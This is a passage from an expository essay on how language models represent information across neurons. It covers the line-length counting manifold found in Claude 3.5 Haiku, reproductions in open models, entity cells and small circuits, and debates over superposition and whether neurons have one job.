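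A code can be fully distributed without any superposition. Suppose a network stores two features, one per unit, and an engineer rotates their directions by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so a weighted sum of the units recovers each feature with no interference.

For the same reason, polysemantic units do not prove that a language model uses superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that units can become polysemantic even when a network has enough units for every feature. Random starting weights can assign two features to the same unit, and training may leave them there. Another reason for caution is that Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model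 as sparsely as purpose-built features do.

The success of sparse autoencoders is weaker evidence than it may seem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers have used them to find millions of features, many of them easier to interpret than individual units. But Barez and colleagues note that they can find interpretable features even without superposition. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests.

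Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a layer can recover more features than it has dimensions if few enough of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this through training. They also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, which normally takes two units per feature. When the features were sparse enough, these networks represented more features than they had units.

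Computing with overlapping features appears to be much harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on families of simple yes-or-no functions. A layer of $m$ units can store the answers to a number of functions that grows exponentially with $m$, but a network of that width can compute only on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them, under certain assumptions about depth and parameters. A long list of feature directions would therefore not show that a model can use each one differently.

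Klindt and colleagues give a reason to expect additive codes in real networks. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs must represent the underlying features up to a linear transformation. One assumption is that the data come from a fixed set of hidden variables, all of which matter for the task. Whether language fits this description is an open question.

The direct test would be to show that one decoder can recover more features from a layer of a language model than the layer has dimensions, to a stated accuracy and on a stated range of texts. This is easy in a toy model because the experimenter chose the features. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers have to estimate the features and their directions from the same activations they want to explain.

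## A population code for line length inside a language model

Even without a complete list of a model's features, researchers can study a variable whose true value is known for every input, such as the number of characters so far in a line of text. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, uses this number to determine where to break a line. They found the closest known match in a language model to a biological population code.

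### The task

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. Its input is a list of tokens without character counts, and it has to infer the line width from where earlier lines ended.

Suppose lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", takes nine with the space before it, so it has to go on the next line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which takes four with the space and fits.

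Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on ordinary prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted newlines in the right places at every width.

### From token lengths to a character count

Each token's vector contains information about the token's length before the first layer. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count. An attention head can't simply add up the lengths, because it takes an average of information from earlier tokens, with weights (its attention) that add up to one.

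Each counting head attends to the previous newline at the start of a line and shifts its attention to recent tokens as the line grows. One head attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over the last four to eight. Tokens average about four characters, so when all the attention is on the newline, the head writes an estimate of roughly 16 characters. When no attention is left on the newline, the line must already have about 12 tokens, and the head writes roughly 48. It then corrects the estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short.

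One such head gives only a crude estimate, but other heads make the switch at different distances from the newline. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. With eleven heads from the first two layers, the $R^2$ rises to 0.97.

### A curved path in six dimensions

A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which is consistent with the model storing the count along a single direction. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

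Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variation among the 150 averages. In the first three, the averages formed a twisting curve similar to a helix. Researchers call such a curve a feature manifold. A single number specifies a point on it, although the curve bends through several dimensions. A linear probe can still recover that number if some weighted sum rises steadily along the curve, as height does on a spiral staircase.

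The bends help because they keep neighbouring counts apart. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, so it can't gain much by making the vectors for high counts very long. Suppose that no vector may be longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, 150 counts are only 0.013 apart. The following path uses four dimensions instead:

$$\mathbf{v}(n) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 5\theta,\ \sin 5\theta), \qquad \theta = 1.8^\circ \times n.$$

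The first two coordinates go around three quarters of a circle as $n$ increases from 1 to 150, and the other two turn five times as fast.

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.013 |
| Three quarters of a circle | 2 | 0.031 |
| Winding path | 4 | 0.113 |
| One dimension per count | 150 | 1.414 |

The winding path puts neighbouring counts more than eight times as far apart as the line does, but it also makes some distant counts more alike, because the faster coordinates repeat every 40 characters. The cosine similarity of two vectors (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) falls to −0.10 for counts 20 characters apart, then rises to 0.65 for counts 40 apart. Counts 40 apart are still separated by a distance of 0.83, so a small error is much more likely to confuse a count with its neighbour than with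 a count 40 characters away.

Haiku's path has a fainter rebound of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues call it ringing, a form of interference that occurs because the counts share dimensions. They also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing. This suggests that the shape comes from packing many ordered values into a few dimensions rather than from anything specific to text.

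### Features that cover the path

Gurnee and colleagues first extracted ten million features from Haiku with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. They plotted each feature's average activation against the character count, as a neuroscientist plots a tuning curve. The plots for ten features had smooth bumps at different positions. For example, one feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65.

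For most counts, two of the ten features are active, and their relative strengths give a position between the two peaks. Place cells cover a track in the same way. The ten features reconstructed the whole path closely, with slight kinks near each feature's own direction. Each feature's response curve also gets wider as the count increases, as in biological representations of number.

Tuning curves were essential to this discovery. When the researchers only read the texts that activated each feature, they saw dozens of features vaguely related to newlines and could not tell them apart. Their earlier attempt to find the mechanism with probes alone had also failed. They had been looking for a single direction and did not know that the line width was stored only at the newline tokens.

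### Comparing the count with the line width

Each newline token's vector represents the width of the line that the token ends, along a curved path similar to the one for the character count. An attention head can compare the width with the count by multiplying the current token's vector by one matrix and an earlier token's vector by another. The dot product of the results determines how much the head attends to the earlier token.

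If the count and the width each lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to count times width. It would rise steadily with both and would not indicate when they were close. On a circle, the head can rotate one path relative to the other. Suppose count $i$ is at an angle of $1.8^\circ \times i$ and width $k$ at $1.8^\circ \times k$. If the head rotates the count forward by $1.8^\circ \times d$, the dot product is

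$$\cos\big(1.8^\circ \times (k - i - d)\big).$$

This is greatest when exactly $d$ characters remain, whatever the line width. It is a cosine tuning curve, like those in the motor cortex, with $d$ as the preferred value.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Haiku, which they call boundary heads, that compare the character count of the current line with the line width. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and the best match was between equal values. One boundary head's matrices transformed these directions so that the similarity reached almost 1 and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

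A single boundary head gives ambiguous information. For example, one produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Haiku has sets of about three boundary heads with different offsets, and their summed output changes evenly over the relevant range. Broadly tuned neurons resolve each other's ambiguities in the same way. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that others had to exist. They also compare the heads' outputs to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall.

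### Deciding whether the word fits

About 90 per cent of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A weighted sum can then compute

$$\text{length of next word} - \text{characters remaining},$$

and the line should break if the result is positive. For "aluminum" it is $9 - 8 = 1$, and for "tin" it is $4 - 8 = -4$. The paths are only slightly curved at this stage, probably because they no longer have to distinguish 150 values.

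Gurnee and colleagues tested a flat boundary of this kind on real text. A randomly chosen place where a newline belongs scores higher than a randomly chosen place where one doesn't 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the model predicted the wrong next word. The researchers did not work out how Haiku handles words made of several tokens, or how it combines the widths of several earlier lines.

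### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the path to test whether Haiku uses it. In an early layer, they deleted the six-dimensional space that contains the path, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They then edited the "aluminum" example by replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. The edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when restricted to the six dimensions.

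They also used the mechanism to create an illusion. The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in lists of changes to computer code. Putting "@@" into the "aluminum" text, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the previous newline and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one.

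The researchers then inserted 180 different pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs moderately reduced the probability of a newline from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}", reduced it a lot. The pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because understanding it led the researchers to a specific failure that nobody would have looked for otherwise.

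### Reproductions in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers have looked for the same mechanism in models they can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several model families on text with 150-character lines. The table gives the layer where a linear probe for the character count worked best, and how much of the variation among the average vectors three directions captured at that layer.

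| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Share in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The better models had smooth, ordered paths. The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size was not decisive, and T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data. In two stronger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, many of the sparse autoencoder features it examined peaked at particular counts. The automatically generated descriptions often did not mention this link to position.

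Unlike in Haiku, the best layer was never one of the first two, and three directions were usually enough, where Haiku needed six. The number of directions may depend on the texts, because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues mixed many, but nobody has yet separated this effect from real differences between the models. T-Tech also found that the path in the stronger models makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. I doubt this means much, since principal component analysis of any smooth path tends to produce waves that fit the range of the data.

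Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B in more detail in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They also found a helix-like path at layer 5, with 96.8 per cent of the variation in three directions. Deleting those directions greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while deleting three random ones had little or no effect. They then trained the model further in two ways and measured how far its line breaks were from the right place.

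| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Average error (characters) | Fit to an ideal helix ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained to predict line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only to improve the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training the helix alone nearly halved the error, although the training never used the model's predictions. But the version with the best helix was not the best at breaking lines. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix coordinates from either trained version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The model depends on the helix, but most of the improvement must have come from other effects of the training, such as changes outside the three supervised directions.

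The mechanism also appears in other tasks. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded over partly overlapping stretches of the sentence, and their total output was greatest just before the end. The same heads helped the model predict where a string of random characters would end if earlier strings had all been the same length. As in Haiku, the representations of current position and target length lay on curved paths that showed ringing, and the heads aligned these paths.

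Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text and found the heads' signal near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. This is good evidence that the mechanism is not limited to one model or to line breaks, although two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to break lines of a fixed width. The path appeared abruptly, at about the time the predictions became accurate. Deleting the space that would later contain the path had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the path formed.

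### Other ordered quantities

*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines how Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B represent four other kinds of ordered quantity: the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the size of a number to the nearest power of ten. Bassi and Tomar conclude that features cover a one-dimensional path cleanly only when a model can compute the quantity from the token itself. They put bracket depth and table columns in this group.

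A single direction captured more than 90 per cent of the variation among the averages for those two quantities. Indentation needed two or three directions and table rows between one and four, depending on the model. The sizes of numbers needed four or five and did not form an ordered path. In Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 features that varied most with bracket depth were selective, with a peak more than three times their average.

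The bracket result is weaker than it looks. In Gemma-2-2B, the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, and only depth 0 was clearly different. Probes for bracket depth were at least 99 per cent accurate on their training data but only 53 to 57 per cent accurate on new data. Bassi and Tomar attribute this gap to the probes learning which bracket symbols tend to occur at each depth. The direction may therefore encode little more than whether the text is inside brackets.

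Their rule also conflicts with the Haiku study. The number of characters in a line depends on every token since the last newline, yet the path and features that represent this number are the clearest known example. How often and how precisely a model needs a quantity may matter more than whether it can be read from a single token. Gurnee and colleagues suspect their results were so clear because Haiku performs the task well.

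Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head "twists" a path, and reported much more twisting for indentation in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models. Their score compares the distances between values before and after the head's transformation. A pure rotation leaves those distances unchanged and would score zero, so a low score does not rule out the kind of rotation that Haiku's boundary heads perform. Swapping parts of the activations between values made their probes much less accurate, but they did not test whether it changed the models' behaviour.

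### How close the match is

The model's code for line length resembles place cells most closely in its geometry. As a rat runs along a track, the firing rates of its place cells also trace a curved path, in a space with one dimension per cell. In both systems, each position activates a few broadly tuned elements.

However, a place cell is a physical part of the brain, whereas a count feature is a direction that a second network found in the model's activations. Ten such directions share six dimensions in Haiku, so they must overlap. How they divide the path may also depend on the second network.

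In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined curved paths for variables such as years and temperatures. Individual features had overlapping, localised tuning curves, as in Haiku. But each path was spread over more features than its dimensions required, and many of the features were partly redundant. For days of the week, different types of autoencoder also divided the space differently.

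Gurnee and colleagues report that dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar tuning curves for the character count, apart from some features that split according to line width. Their dictionaries were all of one type, so another method might divide the path in different places. The evidence for the path itself is stronger, because they could measure it without any features by averaging activations at each count.

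Broad tuning also has a different role in the two systems, because Haiku has no random noise to average out. Probes for its character count were typically off by about five, an error that comes from differences between texts with the same count. Each boundary head is most informative over a different range, so the heads are not backup copies of each other.

Gurnee and colleagues call the biological analogies imperfect and attribute some properties of the code to the constraints of the residual stream. The analogy also covers only the firing rates of place cells, because phase precession has no counterpart in Haiku's count, which depends only on the sizes of the activations at a given token.

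## How many units a language model needs for one fact or one prediction

Line length is a graded quantity, so it makes sense to represent it with several overlapping features. A fact, such as the name of Barack Obama's wife, has no neighbouring values, so a network could in principle store it in a single unit. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether brains do anything similar.

### Concept cells and entity cells

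In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus. One neuron fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for hardly any other picture. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells. They resemble hypothetical grandmother cells, each of which would be the only neuron representing a particular person, but the low odds of finding a grandmother cell are evidence against that interpretation. If an experimenter recorded 100 neurons out of a billion and showed pictures of 100 people, each represented by only one neuron, the chance of finding any match would be about one in 100,000.

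Many cells must therefore represent each concept, and those cells must also represent other concepts. With a million cells per concept and 20,000 concepts, for example, each of a billion neurons would represent 20 concepts on average. For this reason, Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried described the code in 2008 as sparse but not a grandmother-cell code.

In a language model, researchers can check every unit. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. For each of 200 well-known entities, they recorded all the MLP neurons at the last token of the name, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and picked the one that activated most strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the chosen neurons were in the first six layers.

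The researchers tested whether the neurons mattered by multiplying a neuron's activation by a negative number. With a factor of −3, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect. The researchers also took 109 questions that the model could answer, replaced the name in each with "X", gave X the average vector for all entities, and activated the named entity's neuron. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron. Using several neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity out of 79.

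Both tests used strong interventions. The first multiplied a neuron's activation by −3, which makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual output, so the test doesn't show that the model would lose its information about Obama without that neuron. In the second, the researchers chose the strength separately for each entity and sometimes pushed the activation up to 200 times its usual distance from the average. The effects were also weaker and less consistent in other model families.

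Some neurons also appear more than once in Yona and colleagues' list. Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Concept cells similarly respond to related things, as when the Aniston neuron also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. An entity cell is therefore better understood as an early marker for a cluster of related things than as the place where the model stores facts about one of them.

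### A hundred neurons for one distinction

Arora and colleagues started from a prediction and looked for the neurons behind it. After "The parents", a model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on the difference between the scores of the two verbs. They kept the top neurons, called a circuit, and fixed all the other MLP neurons at their average activations. If $m$ is the difference in scores, the faithfulness of the circuit is

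$$\frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where "full" is the normal model and "none" is the model with every MLP neuron fixed. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 units, the circuit by 3.6 and the fixed model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test fixes the circuit and lets the other neurons vary, which should remove the preference.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is roughly one in 2,300 of them.

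Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. This fits the earlier argument about rotation, which applies to the output's coordinates but not to the neurons.

The number is also small because the test isolates one distinction. Fixing a neuron at its average preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to represent the difference between singular and plural. The model needs 100 neurons for that distinction in simple sentences, and many more to process the whole sentence.

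In their second example, a model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". For instance, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named a different state's capital.

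A single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. But it controlled which kind of answer the model gave, not whether the model knew that Austin is the capital of Texas. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example also warrant caution, because the researchers chose them partly for being easy to describe and left out 234 others.

### Whether a neuron has one job

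A circuit can be small even if each neuron in it also does unrelated things elsewhere. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to study a neuron across many texts, and first decide what counts as one neuron. Most current language models use gated MLP neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their input, $g$ and $u$. The neuron passes $g$ through a function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero, and then multiplies the result by $u$. When $g$ is large and positive, the activation is approximately

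$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right].$$

A large positive activation therefore means the input lies along the sum of the two weight vectors, and a large negative one means it lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) note in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that these directions are nearly at right angles, so the two signs correspond to largely unrelated inputs. Researchers treat each sign as a separate unit of analysis, called a neuron pole.

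In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

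The estimate is preliminary, and Cammarata stresses that it depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In Cammarata's view, most apparent mixtures arise because a neuron gains jobs related to its original one during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who had not seen the intermediate step would think the mixture was arbitrary. The estimate also counts poles rather than neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in 81 per cent of neurons, and those neurons still have two jobs each.

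Cammarata also reinterprets the early evidence for superposition, some of which came from his own work. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image network InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. When he retrained the network with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things.

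This is good evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mess in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does, and it does not affect the theory that overlapping features can save space.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what MLP neurons add to the residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts a model is ready to output as words. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases.

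One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of texts that activate the neuron would suggest two unrelated functions, but its output is the same in both cases. Whether "John" is one concept or only one word is debatable. The 1 per cent figure also applies to one occasion at a time, so a neuron could still serve unrelated purposes on different occasions.

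Other comparisons are less favourable to neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random MLP neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with 100 random sparse autoencoder features and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used an automated test where guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in two ordinary models scored 0.565 and 0.605, while those in a model designed to have few active neurons scored 0.866.

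The dispute over whether neurons have one job is partly about whether their weaker activations matter, as results from Shabalin and Piotrowski show. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are wider networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active features at a time. When they used only the texts with the highest activations, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, but when they sampled from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse.

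### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by removing the weak activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations for each token and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the actual next token, on a logarithmic scale.

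The strong activations were also fairly predictable. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though comparison with random text made this an easy test. When that model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, it reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

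These results come from one model, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which use every neuron for every token.

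| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the increase may come from the measure. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9 per cent allows a smaller absolute rise in loss. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. This difference seems unlikely to account for a twentyfold increase. A larger model may represent more things about each token or use more neurons for each thing, and the count alone doesn't show which.

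The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues did not prune the shared expert, which processes every token. Counting it raises the share of active neurons they kept from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12 per cent were enough.

Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only tokens from legal texts, its neurons will all activate most strongly on legal words, whatever they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not apply to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

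An average loss can hide large errors on a few tokens. If the loss was 2, an increase of 2.9 per cent could mean that the probability of every correct token fell by about 6 per cent. It could also mean that the probability of the correct token stayed the same in 49 cases out of 50 and fell to about one eighteenth of its former value in the other. Rare but important behaviour could therefore depend on weak activations that have little effect on the average loss.

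testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related objection, which is that the results may not extend beyond the kinds of text that researchers used. The post suggests testing nonsense, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). These are good suggestions, since unusual inputs are where safety researchers most need an explanation to hold.

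The weak activations also have a joint effect that a simple correction can partly replace. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the pruned model's predictions were poor. They then trained one fixed linear map to adjust each layer's pruned output. With this correction and around 50 neurons per layer, the pruned model's predictions were closer to the original model's than the predictions of a model with transcoders were. The number of neurons needed therefore depends on whether one may correct for the missing ones.

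These counts do not contradict the 100-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement, because they cover everything that affects the next word and were measured with the other neurons set to zero instead of to their averages.

### The random-direction control

Researchers usually infer what a neuron means from the texts that activate it most. But the texts that score highest along a random direction can also share a clear theme. Suppose a collection of texts covers 10,000 topics, and the activations for each topic cluster around their own centre. A random direction gives each topic an arbitrary score. The highest of the 10,000 scores will typically be nearly four standard deviations above the average and about a quarter of a standard deviation above the next highest. If the scores of texts on the same topic differ by much less than that gap, nearly all of the top 20 texts will be on one topic,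 even though the direction has no role in the network.

A researcher can control for this by testing random directions from the same layer in the same way, with the same texts and the same judge, who should not know which are neurons and which are random directions. Neurons' scores are evidence that neurons are special only to the extent that they are higher than the scores for random directions. An estimate such as Cammarata's 90 per cent is hard to interpret without a matching figure for random directions.

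Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem for whole networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" brain regions because it tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that several interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can also give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

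The search for entity cells faces this risk because it picks the highest-scoring of about half a million neurons. A neuron's score is its squared average activation divided by the standard deviation of its activation across prompts. With two prompts, activations of 3.00 and 3.01 score about 1,800, while activations of 8 and 10 score 81. A neuron whose activations are nearly equal by chance can therefore outscore one that responds much more strongly. The comparison with another entity's neuron guards against this, because a neuron selected by chance should not restore facts about the right person.

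Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence that neurons have a special status, even though other directions can look meaningful. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the largest pair, with a million features each, only about 22,000 features reappeared in the second transcoder, and nearly half of those matched a single neuron. With one training method, features that did not match a neuron stayed close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions. Some of these features still appeared interpretable. With another method, most of the features in use moved well away from their starting directions, so the result depends partly on the training method.

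In the same study, seven of the eight clearest character-count features in Gemma 3 4B had a tuning curve that closely followed that of a single MLP neuron. The features that cover the path in the line-length code may therefore correspond to physical parts of the model more often than the Haiku study alone suggests.

### Readable neurons and distributed facts

A fact could be distributed even if every neuron had one clear job, because a fact often combines several jobs. For example, one group of neurons might raise the scores of places in Texas while another raises the scores of state capitals.

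| | Austin | Dallas | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" neurons | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| "Capital" neurons | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups are interpretable, but neither contains the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. The model answers "Austin" because it is the only answer that both groups support. Neurons in motor cortex jointly specify a direction in much the same way. In the circuit that Arora and colleagues found, one neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". It contributes to the answer without representing anything about Texas.

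Several neurons can also support the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose Austin leads by 3 units and twelve neurons each add half a unit to that lead. A researcher has to switch off seven of them before another answer wins, even if the role of each is clear. An attempt to delete dangerous knowledge by removing the most obvious neuron may therefore leave the answer unchanged.

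These findings are compatible because they concern two of the three meanings of "distributed". The need to change many neurons is evidence of redundancy, while the estimates by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap concern sharing, or how many things one neuron represents. A network can have little sharing and a great deal of redundancy. The number of neurons needed per token does not directly measure any of the three, because a high count could come from many separate facts or from many copies of a few.

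Some information is still shared across neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three polysemantic neurons active in one layer and no neuron dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons identified the colour more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. Detectors that used neurons recognised the phrases very well, but almost none of the chosen neurons had the phrase in the text that activated it most strongly. For 76 per cent of the phrases, a transcoder had a feature that did. The model may represent these phrases with a shared code, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether it uses such features, and a detector can succeed by picking up something that often accompanies the phrase.

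Synergy is harder to see by studying neurons one at a time. If two neurons are backups for each other, switching off either has little effect, but switching off both has a large one. If an answer requires both neurons, switching off either does as much damage as switching off both. An experimenter has to remove the neurons separately and together to tell these cases apart, even when each neuron's label is already known.

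## Whether trained spiking networks use rates or timing

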